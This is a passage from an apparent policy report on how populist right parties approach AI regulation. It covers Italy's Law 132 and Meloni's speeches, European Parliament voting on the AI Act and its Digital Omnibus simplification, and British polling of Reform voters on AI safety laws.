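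The law also makes it a crime to cause unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices of someone without their consent, if the material could pass for genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison, and prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim. Meloni herself had sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic videos that used her face. The law instructs the government to create ways of blocking and removing illegally generated content. Reform UK and the AfD attack comparable powers as censorship, but the Italian law shows that a populist right party does not have to see every such rule that way.

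The law provides little new money. The state may invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications, partly to create national champions, but the money comes from an existing venture capital fund. Apart from €600,000 for trials at the foreign ministry, the law must not increase public spending. The observatory must use existing staff and money, which suggests that enforcement was not a priority. By contrast, the German law that the AfD ridiculed came with 43 new federal posts.

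### What it leaves out on frontier models

Law 132 imposes no additional duties on the makers of frontier models, because Article 3 rules out any obligations beyond those of the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. The same article treats cybersecurity as an essential precondition and calls for controls against attempts to alter a model's behaviour or safety settings. Without new obligations, though, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce this provision against a company that already complies with the Act. Burelli writes in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* that the law's definition of "AI models" is ambiguous. Britain, France and Germany have set up bodies to test frontier models, but Law 132 does not create one.

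One article could still matter for AI safety. It requires the government to create offences for people who, deliberately or through negligence, fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The offences would apply only if the failure put lives, public safety or state security in concrete danger, but nobody would need to have been hurt. In principle, they could apply to the maker of a chatbot built on a frontier model. Parliament gave the government twelve months to write them by decree, with a possible 60-day extension. Their practical value depends mainly on which safety measures the decree treats as compulsory.

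### The vote and the opposition's objections

The Senate gave the bill final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions, as Alfieri reported in the Catholic daily Avvenire. The vote split largely along government and opposition lines. The governing parties supported the bill, and the main opposition parties, the Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, voted against it, as did Italia Viva, a small centrist party.

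The speeches in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) show little disagreement about whether to regulate AI, although the vote looked partisan. Susanna Camusso, a Democrat and former union leader, called the bill a missed opportunity because it did too little for investment and training. She said only 4.7% of Italian companies with more than ten employees were investing in AI. Luigi Spagnolli, from the group for the autonomous regions, acknowledged that the bill faithfully followed EU guidance but dismissed it as a bureaucratic exercise.

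Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement opposed the bill even though he was standing in as one of its rapporteurs. He objected that the lower house had removed the requirement for ethics committees to approve certain uses of health data. He also thought a ban on "unlawful interference" in democratic debate was dangerously vague, since nobody had defined the term or decided who would enforce the ban. Elsewhere, the populist right usually makes this kind of free speech objection.

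Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva criticised the exemption for national security and defence. He also attacked the "new techno-financial oligarchs" who, in his view, dictated terms to the American president. Marco Lombardo of Azione, another centrist, argued for lighter rules, saying that Europe could not win a contest between America and China by acting as the referee. He compared Italy's €1 billion with the €200 billion he said China was investing.

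Lombardo also objected that supervision belonged with independent authorities, not with agencies that the government sets up and whose leaders it appoints. The prime minister's office oversees both AgID and the ACN. Italy had an obvious alternative in its data protection authority, which had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The authority keeps its existing powers, but the coalition gave most of the new ones to agencies closer to the government. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, so this is a serious criticism of how Italy supervises employers, hospitals and police forces. The criticism hardly applies to frontier models, which Brussels supervises.

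### Meloni on work, dignity and autonomous agents

Meloni has talked about AI more often and for longer than most leaders of the populist right. She raised it at the United Nations in September 2023, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*. In a message to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, published by the Italian Government, she asked for global governance mechanisms and for AI that was "human-scale, human-controlled and human-centred". The following month she hosted the G7 summit in Puglia, which included a session partly about AI.

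Meloni's most consistent concern about AI is its effect on work. She told a conference on AI and employment that earlier machines replaced physical labour, whereas AI replaces the intellect. 9colonne reported her fear that this would make workers obsolete and shrink the middle class. She went further in July 2026 at the congress of UIL, one of Italy's largest union confederations. Radiocor's *AI: Meloni, preservare lavoro e distribuzione ricchezza, rischi reali* quotes her as saying the risk is "very real" that millions of people will lose their place in the labour market while wealth becomes ever more concentrated. She said that work was also a matter of dignity, identity and taking part in community life.

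Meloni came closest to discussing AI safety in the same speech. She explained that an AI agent keeps pursuing its goal after its user has stopped giving instructions, involves other agents, and has no limits except those someone has specified. She asked whether the person who gave the first command, the platform or the programmer is to blame if the agent causes damage. She said nobody could answer this yet and promised to raise it again with the G7. Law 132 required her own government to write rules on criminal and civil liability for AI, so it could have begun to answer the question for Italy. Liability rules mostly settle who pays or goes to prison after damage occurs, while testing a model before release is meant to prevent the damage.

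Meloni made similar points in her speech to the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. Euronews' *Meloni su intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that she proposed global standards to protect work, privacy and "human sovereignty". La Stampa published the speech on 14 September (Spadaro, *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia*, 2026). That day Secolo d'Italia, once the official newspaper of Fratelli d'Italia's post-fascist predecessors, presented it as Meloni putting big tech up against the wall (*Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech*, 2026). The right-wing press was thus willing to present Meloni as a tech sceptic, though her law places few burdens on technology companies.

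### The Vatican's influence

Some of this vocabulary comes from the Catholic Church. ANSA (2024) reported that in April 2024 Meloni said Italy's G7 presidency would build on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles the Vatican launched in 2020 with partners including Microsoft and IBM. She also invited Pope Francis to the G7 summit in Puglia, the first a pope had attended, and called his words an inspiration to every leader there. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI, has chaired the Italian government's committee on AI and journalism.

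The pressure continued under Leo XIV. Before the Evian summit, bishops' conferences appealed to G7 leaders to govern AI properly, according to Santucci's *L'IA arriva al G7* (2026). Outlook India reported that Leo also called for stronger oversight and regulation.

It is harder to show that the Church changed the law. Law 132 puts human beings at the centre and reserves important decisions for doctors and judges, but the AI Act also describes its approach as human-centric. The coalition did not adopt the most specific demand that Francis made in Puglia. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that he wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Law 132 does not cover the armed forces' work on national defence, though they must still respect fundamental rights.

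The Church probably matters more for how Italian politicians argue about AI. It gives a conservative party reasons to limit technology that do not sound as if they came from the left or Brussels. A party that has quoted two popes on human dignity would find it awkward to dismiss AI safety as a progressive fad. Reform UK and the AfD have no comparable authority to cite.

### Italy in the Council

The government's actions in Brussels are better evidence of its position on frontier models than Meloni's speeches, and they suggest that it prefers lighter rules. Italy joined France and Germany in backing the 2023 proposal for self-regulation. A few months later it accepted the compromise with binding duties, as did every other member state. Italy's resistance to binding rules was not distinctively right-wing, since the German chancellor was then a Social Democrat and the French president a liberal.

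Where Italy stands on the Digital Omnibus is harder to establish because ambassadors usually settle the Council's negotiating position in private and by consensus, without a roll call. In January 2026 Meloni and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, jointly called for less EU bureaucracy, which suggests sympathy for a package that delays and simplifies EU rules. But the package barely touches the rules on frontier AI, so even firm support for it would reveal little about Italy's view of them.

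Italy has also supported softer commitments. According to the G7 Research Group, the leaders at Evian unanimously agreed to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This is closer to frontier safety than anything in Law 132, but Donald Trump also agreed to it, which suggests the commitment was not very demanding.

### American suppliers and the Lega

The coalition talks of technological sovereignty but still depends on American companies. The Senate's first version of Law 132 required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy. The lower house deleted this requirement, leaving only the option of favouring suppliers that keep strategic data in the country. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that G7 leaders discussed giving a few "trusted partners" access to the most advanced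 American models in June 2026. A government that hopes to become a trusted partner has a reason not to antagonise Washington with strict rules.

The clearest difference between the partners concerned Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In January 2025 reports emerged of talks on a five-year contract, worth about €1.5 billion, for encrypted government and military communications. Meloni denied having signed anything. By March her defence minister, Guido Crosetto, a co-founder of Fratelli d'Italia, was saying the talks had stalled because the argument had become about Musk. The Lega urged the government to press ahead and choose Starlink over a French-led rival. The dispute was not about AI, but it shows that the Lega worries less than Fratelli d'Italia about depending on an American supplier, at least when the alternative is French.

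The Lega also seems less inclined to restrict AI. In 2023 its leader, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini, called the data protection authority's action against ChatGPT disproportionate. Giuseppe Valditara, the education minister and an ally of the Lega, began testing AI assistants in a few school classes in 2024. Neither case concerned frontier safety, on which the Lega appears to have no position of its own.

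The Lega helped pass Law 132, Italy's AI law. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) lists Gianni Rosa of Fratelli d'Italia and Tilde Minasi of the Lega as joint rapporteurs. The Lega has campaigned against Milan's restrictions on cars, so it knows how to turn a technical rule into a grievance, but it has not done this with AI.

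### Conviction or office

Italy shows that a populist right party can regulate AI without making it a partisan issue. A sceptic would reply that Meloni had little choice, since EU law dictated the content of the rules, coalition discipline secured the votes, and any prime minister would want to sound responsible at a summit.

EU law explains much of Italy's approach. The AI Act already covered frontier models, and the European Commission had objected in 2024 that parts of the Italian bill overlapped with it, which helps explain the clause ruling out new obligations. But the Act did not oblige Italy to write a framework law, require parental consent for children or plan offences for dangerous safety failures. Fratelli d'Italia also does not agree with Brussels on everything, even in government. Michalski (2025), in *Divided in groups, united in positions*, found that the party opposed deeper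 EU integration on both climate and security. The AI Act was easier to accept, though, because it cost Italian voters and companies far less than climate policy did.

Coalition discipline best explains the position of the Lega, whose leader had shown little enthusiasm for restricting AI. It does not explain Meloni's position, because she leads the coalition. Hosting the G7 cannot fully explain it either, since she took up the subject before Italy's presidency began and was still raising it with trade unionists eighteen months after it ended. Her concern about work and dignity therefore looks sincere, or at least lasting.

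The sceptic has the better case on frontier safety. When Meloni's government was free to choose, it first preferred self-regulation and later added no duties beyond those it had accepted in Brussels. Its acquiescence could weaken if the AI Act became unpopular or Washington imposed economic costs over it.

Losing power would be a harder test of whether these parties would make AI safety a partisan issue. Italy has to hold an election by the end of 2027, and the left and right are almost level in the polls. If a left-wing government then proposed strict AI rules, Fratelli d'Italia would no longer have a law of its own to defend. To oppose the rules, Meloni would still have to explain why she was contradicting three years of her own speeches, while Salvini would have much less to retract.

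## How populist right parties vote on AI law in the European Parliament

The European Parliament has held four main votes on AI law since June 2023, none of them about frontier models alone. Populist right parties do not all sit in the same group there. Fratelli d'Italia and the Lega, for example, govern Italy together but sit in different groups. Most members from populist right parties supported the AI Act in 2024, and in March 2026 nearly all of them backed plans to simplify and delay it. In June 2026 most abstained on the final deal, largely because they thought it changed too little.

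### Three groups to the right of the EPP

Before the 2024 election, most of these parties belonged to the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) or to Identity and Democracy (ID). Michalski describes how they then reorganised into three groups, all to the right of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes Germany's Christian Democrats and Spain's People's Party.

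The ECR includes Fratelli d'Italia, the Sweden Democrats and PiS (Law and Justice), which governed Poland until 2023. Hungary's Fidesz, Austria's FPÖ and the Czech party ANO founded Patriots for Europe. The RN and the Lega joined from ID, and Vox joined from the ECR. ID had expelled the AfD shortly before the election, so the AfD formed Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) with several smaller parties.

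Foreign policy separates the groups more than economics does. Michalski compared Fratelli d'Italia (ECR), Fidesz (Patriots) and the AfD (ESN), and found that all three criticised the EU's climate programme but differed over Russia and Ukraine. The groups also differ in status, since the mainstream groups let the ECR chair committees but try to keep the Patriots and ESN out of such posts. Neither difference gives the groups an obvious reason to disagree about AI.

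### The votes on the AI Act

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* reported. The position already included duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The totals do not show which parties abstained, but the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) list PiS member Jadwiga Wiśniewska among the 83 who voted for the text in committee on 11 May.

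The final vote, on 13 March 2024, is better evidence because members were deciding on the text that would become law, including its duties on general-purpose models. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ECR voted 38 to 8 in favour, with 13 abstentions, and ID voted 41 to 1 in favour, with 11 abstentions. The Left was the only group in which a majority voted against.

Combining the figures for groups and countries shows roughly how some parties voted. Only one French member abstained and only one ID member voted against, so at most two of the RN members who voted could have abstained or voted against. The RN therefore backed the law from which Marine Le Pen now wants exemptions. No Polish member voted against and only one abstained, so PiS voted almost unanimously in favour. No Italian member voted against, so nobody from Fratelli d'Italia or the Lega did.

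The AfD abstained. Anderson complained that the other parties had blocked the detailed amendments the AfD had tabled through ID since the summer of 2023.

The vote covered the whole Act, but these parties evidently did not think the frontier duties were a good enough reason to reject it.

### The AI part of the Digital Omnibus

The Parliament voted on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 26 March 2026 to set its negotiating position and on 16 June to approve its deal with the member states. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The figures come from HowTheyVote.eu and, for March, from the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

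| | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus position, March 2026 | Omnibus deal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Parliament | 523–46–49 | 569–45–23 | 423–57–174 |
| ECR | 38–8–13 | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
| ID | 41–1–11 | Dissolved | Dissolved |
| Patriots | Not yet founded | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| ESN | Not yet founded | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |

According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the deal postponed some obligations and removed overlapping rules on machinery safety. It also banned tools that create fake nude images of people without their consent or help to create child sexual abuse material. Companies would only have to support their staff in learning about AI, not ensure that they reached a particular level of AI literacy, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Slovenian regulator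 AKOS noted in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The right-wing ECR, Patriots and ESN groups abstained because they wanted the deal to simplify the rules further. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a PiS member who spoke for the ECR, thought the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The liberal group Renew also wanted more simplification, but most of its members voted for the deal.

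Before the final vote, the Patriots tabled a motion to let members vote on amendments instead of the agreed deal, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). The Patriots had three amendments ready and the ECR eleven. The motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The three groups had 174 members taking part in the final vote, so about 40 of them must have declined to support the motion, even if all 135 votes in favour came from those groups.

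### Whether the votes touched frontier models

The European Parliament's list of votes for March, *Résultats des votes* (2026), shows that the right-wing groups proposed changes to the AI Act's scope, its list of banned practices, the rules for smaller companies and the dates when various duties apply. No amendment on the list targeted Articles 51 to 56, which contain the duties on general-purpose models, including the testing of frontier models.

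The dispute closest to frontier AI was about who supervises products built on frontier models. The Commission had proposed to give its AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as a chatbot from OpenAI. The Office would also supervise AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The Patriots tried to delete this proposal but lost by 443 votes to 195. The ECR's two amendments to the same article also failed.

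If the Patriots' amendment had passed, national authorities would have kept more power over chatbots and other products, but the AI Office would still have supervised the models behind them. The amendment is therefore better evidence of distrust of Brussels than of opposition to safety testing.

### Technological sovereignty

Sarah Knafo, a French ESN member from Éric Zemmour's party Reconquête, led the Parliament's 2025 report on technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure. Groups bid for reports with points allotted according to their size, so even a small, isolated group can get one. The lead author drafts the text and negotiates over it, but the other groups can amend it heavily.

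In July 2025 the Parliament adopted the resulting resolution, which concerned Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers and did not bind the Commission. The three right-wing groups together had fewer than 200 of the 720 seats, so they could not have passed it alone. Without a breakdown by group, the result doesn't show whether the populist right was united in supporting it.

A Patriots amendment to the omnibus in March 2026 is more revealing because members voted separately on its two sentences. The first would have let small and medium-sized companies comply with some high-risk duties in a simplified way. It lost by 427 votes to 206. The second would have limited this relief to AI trained on computers in the EU. It lost by 479 votes to 112.

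At least 94 members were therefore willing to loosen the rules for small companies but not to add a condition that favoured European computing. The Patriots and ESN together have 112 members, so the ECR probably supplied few of the votes for that condition. This would be consistent with Fratelli d'Italia and PiS being closer to Washington than the RN is. The amendment also resembles Le Pen's policy of lighter rules mainly for French companies.

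### The EPP's choice of partners

The EPP can now pass laws without the centre-left. In June 2026 it had 184 members, the ECR 81, the Patriots 85 and ESN 27. Together they had a majority, with 377 of the 718 sitting members. The EPP could also reach a majority with the Social Democrats and Renew, who together had 213. It can therefore choose its partners issue by issue, as long as its own members vote together.

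In November 2025, the EPP sided with the right to cut companies' duties on sustainability reporting and on checking their suppliers. Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025) reported that all three groups to the EPP's right backed its plan, which passed by 382 votes to 249. The Patriots welcomed a "political shift", while the Left called the majority a "fascist-Conservative alliance".

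When the Parliament adopted its position on the AI omnibus in March, the EPP voted with the centre, alongside the Social Democrats and Renew. The same day, the Parliament voted by 389 to 206 to open negotiations on a law to speed up the deportation of migrants. The EPP and the three right-wing groups supplied most of that majority, and most Social Democrats and Greens voted against.

The EPP did not need the right's votes to pass the omnibus. Without them, the March position would still have passed by 387 votes to 45. In June, the EPP, the Social Democrats and Renew cast 338 of the 423 votes in favour, while the three groups on the right cast only 33.

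None of the right-wing groups' own amendments passed in March. The ECR's most successful one won 220 votes. The 167 EPP members who voted on the omnibus that day could have carried any ECR amendment that went to a roll call if they had backed it. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, the ECR Group complained that the EPP's and Renew's votes did not match their public statements about cutting regulation.

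The EPP itself wanted to loosen the AI Act, though, and achieved part of that aim with the centre-left. In Pressefeuer's *Österreichische ÖVP-Abgeordnete treiben Deregulierung der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Europa voran*, the Austrian EPP member Lukas Mandl argued that innovation should come before regulation and that Europe should stop seeing AI primarily as a danger.

The possibility of a right-wing majority may also have helped the EPP in negotiations, because the Social Democrats knew it had other partners. Müller, who hoped to exploit this, said the ECR had already shifted parts of the EPP and Renew on migration and would now try to do the same on economic policy. If the Commission ever proposed weakening the duties on frontier models, the EPP would again have to choose between the Social Democrats and the parties to its right.

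### How the national parties voted

Every ECR and Patriots member who voted in March 2026 supported the Parliament's position on the omnibus. The entries for 2024 and June 2026 are partly inferred from group and country totals.

| Party | Group in 2026 | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus position, March 2026 | Omnibus deal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fratelli d'Italia | ECR | None against | For | Probably abstained |
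| PiS | ECR | For, with at most one abstention | For | Probably abstained |
| Sweden Democrats | ECR | Unclear | For | For |
| RN | Patriots | For, with at most two exceptions | For | Probably abstained |
| Lega | Patriots | Mostly for | For | Probably abstained |
| Vox | Patriots | Probably abstained | For | Unclear |
| Fidesz | Patriots | Unclear | For | Unclear |
| PVV | Patriots | No members | For | Probably against |
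| FPÖ | Patriots | Unclear | For | Unclear |
| AfD | ESN | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| Konfederacja | Patriots and ESN | No members | Split | ESN members abstained or were absent |

In June, 32 Italian members abstained, about as many as Fratelli d'Italia and the Lega have combined. So did 57 French members, a total that must have included members of the RN. Szczepanski (2026) noted in *AI Omnibus* that most French members of Renew and the Socialists also abstained, so French reservations were not limited to the right.

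**PiS** supported the AI Act in 2024 and a lighter version of it in 2026. It adopted a national AI strategy while in government in 2020, so it has no record of opposing AI policy in general. Its allies have fought much harder over platform speech rules. In January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki, who won office with PiS's backing, vetoed the law that would have applied the Digital Services Act in Poland. He objected that it would let officials order the removal of online content, which he called administrative censorship.

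Nawrocki's veto denied the Polish regulator the powers to enforce the Digital Services Act properly, although the act still applies directly in Poland, as in every member state. He could also veto a Polish law applying the AI Act. That would hamper supervision of employers or hospitals, though not of frontier models.

**Konfederacja**, a Polish alliance of nationalists and free-market libertarians, has MEPs in two parliamentary groups. In March its members in the Patriots voted for the omnibus position, while its two in ESN, Marcin Sypniewski and Stanisław Tyszka, abstained. Their abstention probably had little to do with AI, since in the next vote they also abstained on a United Nations convention about the judicial sale of ships, which the Parliament approved by 605 votes to 3. In Poland, Konfederacja sided with PiS against the law applying the Digital Services Act, but there is no solid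 evidence of its position on frontier safety.

**Vox** seems to have moved from doubting the AI Act to supporting a looser version of it. Its member Mazaly Aguilar abstained in 2024. Four Spanish members abstained in total, and Vox had four members, so the whole delegation may have abstained. In March 2026, all six Vox members supported the omnibus position. There is little solid evidence of what Vox wants from AI law in Spain, which matters because the party may soon join the government.

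**Fidesz** sat outside any group in 2024, and the totals do not show how it voted on the AI Act or on the June deal. Its record in Hungary is clearer on state surveillance than on AI companies. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's majority banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify participants. Critics argued that this breached the AI Act's limits on biometric surveillance. In 2023 the AfD had asked for a ban on most real-time surveillance of this kind, so the two parties disagree about one of the Act's best-known restrictions.

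The PVV, the Dutch party led by Geert Wilders, probably cast all six of the Patriots' votes against the deal in June. Exactly six Dutch members voted against it, and the PVV won six seats in 2024. This isn't proof, because a few of the six could have belonged to left-wing groups. The PVV's reasons are unclear, and it had backed the Parliament's position three months earlier.

The PVV was more pragmatic in office. Zsolt Szabó, a PVV politician, was the Dutch state secretary for digital affairs from July 2024 until the party left the government in June 2025. In April 2025 he presented a policy that let public bodies use generative AI under certain conditions. But he was acting for a four-party coalition, and the policy concerned the government's own use of AI.

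**The FPÖ**'s six MEPs all supported the omnibus position in March 2026. This hardly distinguishes the party from its conservative rival, Mandl's ÖVP, which promoted the omnibus as deregulation. There is no solid evidence of the FPÖ's national policy on frontier AI, so the vote shows little beyond a willingness to simplify the Act.

**The Sweden Democrats** voted for the omnibus both times. In June, every Swedish member took part, none abstained, and no ECR member voted against, so the party must have voted in favour while most of its group abstained. One likely reason is that Arba Kokalari, who led the work on the omnibus with an Irish liberal, belongs to the Moderates, the party leading the government that the Sweden Democrats had kept in office since 2022. The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called in June 2025 for a pause in applying the AI Act, but he was speaking as a Moderate, and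 there is no solid evidence that the Sweden Democrats have a separate position on frontier safety.

### Whether they act as a bloc

Political scientists often measure a group's unity with an index that Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland devised:

agreement = (largest − ½ × rest) / total

Here "largest" is the number of members who chose the most common option (for, against or abstain), "rest" is the number of other members who took part, and "total" is the sum of the two. The index is 1 if all members make the same choice and 0 if they split equally among the three options. The Patriots' index in June 2026 was (51 − 13) / 77, or 0.49.

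| | March 2024 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECR | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| ID, later the Patriots | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| ESN | Not yet founded | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All the listed groups together | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| EPP, for comparison | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Almost the whole Parliament voted the same way in March 2026, so the amendments are a better test than the perfect scores. Most ECR and Patriots amendments that went to a roll call received between 189 and 220 votes in favour, slightly more than the 184 members of the three groups who took part in that day's final vote on the omnibus. The three groups therefore appear to support each other regularly when one of them proposes to lighten the AI Act.

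They were less united in June, when they had to decide whether to accept a compromise. The Patriots were the least united group in the Parliament on that vote. ANO, which leads the Czech government, must have supplied some of the Patriots' 20 votes in favour, since 17 of the 19 Czech members who took part supported the deal. Being in government does not fully explain the split, because Fratelli d'Italia, which also governs, probably abstained. The Patriots' divisions are not limited to AI, as EUmatrix also found them splitting or abstaining on several parts of a housing report.

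The index somewhat exaggerates the disagreement in June. Members who accepted the deal and members who abstained because they found it too timid both wanted a lighter AI Act and differed mainly over tactics. The parties disagreed on substance about where companies should train their models, and that disagreement is more likely to last because it follows from their different attitudes to America.

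These parties therefore vote as a loose bloc to reduce general AI regulation, but not to support digital sovereignty. It is unknown whether they would vote together on frontier safety, because neither the EPP nor any group to its right has yet forced a separate vote on it.

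## What these parties' voters think about AI

Most populist right members of the European Parliament want a lighter AI Act. Populist right voters seem more cautious about AI, at least in Britain, where the evidence is most detailed. But few people choose a party because of AI, so these voters could change their views quickly if a leader they trust took a clear position.

### Reform voters and AI laws

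*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reported on a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults, which philanthropic donors funded. When respondents had to choose between two statements, 85% agreed that Britain needs strong laws to force companies to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly.

Stone breaks this result down by people's attitudes to AI rather than by party, but the overall figures still limit how many Reform supporters could have preferred to trust the companies. About 23% of the sample supported Reform. Even if everyone who preferred to trust the companies had been a Reform supporter, they would have made up only 43% of the party's supporters, and the true figure is surely much lower.

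The survey also sorted people into six groups by how they felt about AI. Three of these groups made up roughly three-quarters of Reform's support, judging by the figures in Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the online version of the report.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Would vote Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | 40% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 25% |
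| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 34% |

Most Reform voters are therefore probably worried about AI, and many have never used it.

It is harder to predict how these voters would react to an actual AI bill, because 80% of the public do not trust the government to control AI. More in Common found that Reform supporters had less trust than other voters in every institution to introduce new technology, especially Ofcom, universities and the EU, so a bill that put Ofcom in charge would start at a disadvantage with them. An independent regulator might do better. Regulators had the best net rating of any institution in Diffusion's survey, at +26, while the AI Security Institute had −8, and 54% had no opinion of it.

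Very few voters see AI as a top issue. When asked which issues mattered most, 29% chose the cost of living and 23% chose immigration, while AI was in the low single digits. A Reform voter who wants strict AI laws is therefore unlikely to leave the party over the issue.

The 85% figure does not show what people think about frontier models in particular. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reported that 73% of the British public favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence and that 71% supported a licensing regime. ControlAI campaigns for such measures, and a sponsor's choice of questions can greatly affect a poll's results. For example, 70% of Diffusion's respondents wanted to restrict AI companies' use of copyrighted work, but a poll for a technology industry association concluded that voters would back copyright reform that helped AI, according to Advanced Television's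 *Research* (2026).

### The power of billionaires

Reform voters were more inclined to curb the power of billionaires than to support business, according to Diffusion. The table leaves out unsure respondents, who made up 11% of Reform voters and a smaller share of the other parties' voters.

| Would vote | Rein in billionaires | Support business and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |
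| Reform | 55% | 34% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Green | 90% | 6% |

Conservative voters were the most sympathetic to business. The sample included around 640 Reform supporters, so the true figure could be only half rather than 55%, but they clearly preferred the first answer. A Reform leader who attacked technology billionaires would have an audience among the party's supporters, though a less united one than a Green leader would have.

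This is weaker evidence of support for AI safety. As Stone shows, the first statement was that billionaires and wealthy corporations use technologies like AI either to enrich themselves at workers' expense or to control people's lives. It did not mention testing, licences or any other rule, so someone could agree with it because they want higher taxes on the rich. It did not mention America either, although Diffusion's summary page, *UK AI Compass*, describes the result as a wish to rein in "US tech billionaires". That page also puts the figure for Labour voters at 73% instead of 62%, so small differences between parties deserve little weight.

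### Dependence on America and competition with China

69% of the public thought that relying on American technology made Britain too dependent on foreign powers, and only 15% thought it kept the country competitive. To find out what drives this feeling, Diffusion randomly split respondents into three groups. It asked the first how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. For the second it added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and for the third "before China does". The table shows how many answered "extremely" or "very" important.

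| Would vote | No country named | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | 53% | 57% | 69% |
| Conservative | 56% | 69% | 63% |
| Labour | 65% | 71% | 69% |
| Green | 37% | 57% | 34% |

Mentioning China raised the figure for Reform voters by 16 points, and mentioning America raised it by four. Only about 210 Reform voters saw each version, so the four-point rise could easily be chance, and the 16-point rise is not far outside the margin of error. But among Disengaged Traditionalists and Alarmed Populists, two groups in which Reform is strong, more people answered "extremely important" to the American version than to the Chinese one.

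It is not certain which question people answered. A chart in Stone's report gives the same percentages for the importance of strong laws to regulate AI, but the added phrases make more sense after a question about developing AI, so people probably answered that one.

If so, the experiment is somewhat encouraging for both paths. A party that warns about China usually wants its country to build AI faster, and Washington has used that argument against regulation. A party that complains about dependence on America can demand either British suppliers or limits on American companies. Reform voters' answers do not show which they would want.

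### Voters who left Labour

About 44% of people who voted Labour in 2024 said in December 2025 that they would do so again. Those leaving the party were markedly more worried about AI than those staying. But people who are unhappy with the government may be gloomy about many things, so this does not mean that AI drove them away.

Stone argues that trust decides where worried voters go, with those who still believe the state can act moving to the Greens and those who have given up on it moving to Reform. The survey's figures support this only weakly. Just 3% of Alarmed Populists trusted the government to control AI, yet slightly more of the group favoured the Greens (28%) than Reform (25%). Diffusion also compares four regions. London fits the theory, with the least distrust and the smallest gain for Reform. But among the other three, Reform gained most in Scotland, where distrust was lowest,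 and least in the East Midlands, where it was highest.

The survey also took place before Andy Burnham became prime minister. More in Common (2026) found in September that Reform was gaining much less from dislike of Labour than it had under Keir Starmer, because Burnham had improved Labour's image. Some of the voters who had moved to Reform may therefore have left it since the survey.

People who switch from Labour to Reform may bring more tech-sceptic views with them. In a poll for the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, 60% of these switchers wanted workers and unions to have an equal say with business over AI, About Manchester reported. The figure for the whole public was 50%. Reform would have to consider such voters to keep them, though its leaders show no sign of wanting unions to have more power.

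### Which arguments people found persuasive

The same survey tested five recorded messages about AI policy. People moved a slider while listening, then gave each message a considered score out of 100. The scores below come from Stone.

| Message | Everyone | Disengaged Traditionalists | Alarmed Populists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay creators whose work trains AI | 75 | 73 | 84 |
| Let an independent regulator test AI and switch it off | 73 | 72 | 79 |
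| Give workers and unions a say | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| Keep AI under human control | 70 | 71 | 77 |
| Promote innovation with clear, risk-based rules | 67 | 69 | 61 |

Of the five messages, the one about human control was closest to the fear of superintelligence, and it won people over slowly. Ten seconds in, its average score was 54, the lowest of the five. In focus groups in April 2026, some participants called the idea scaremongering or said that someone could pull the plug. They may take the idea more seriously now, after the prime minister's warning in November.

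The regulator message was more popular, although the policy it described would give the AI Security Institute much the same powers that people worried about loss of control want it to have. Voters in the groups that lean towards Reform seem quite willing to support frontier rules if the message describes a specific power instead of a distant catastrophe. But respondents only rated how persuasive each message was, so the results don't show whether the messages changed their minds. Respondents also didn't hear the rebuttals and party names that they would hear in a real campaign.

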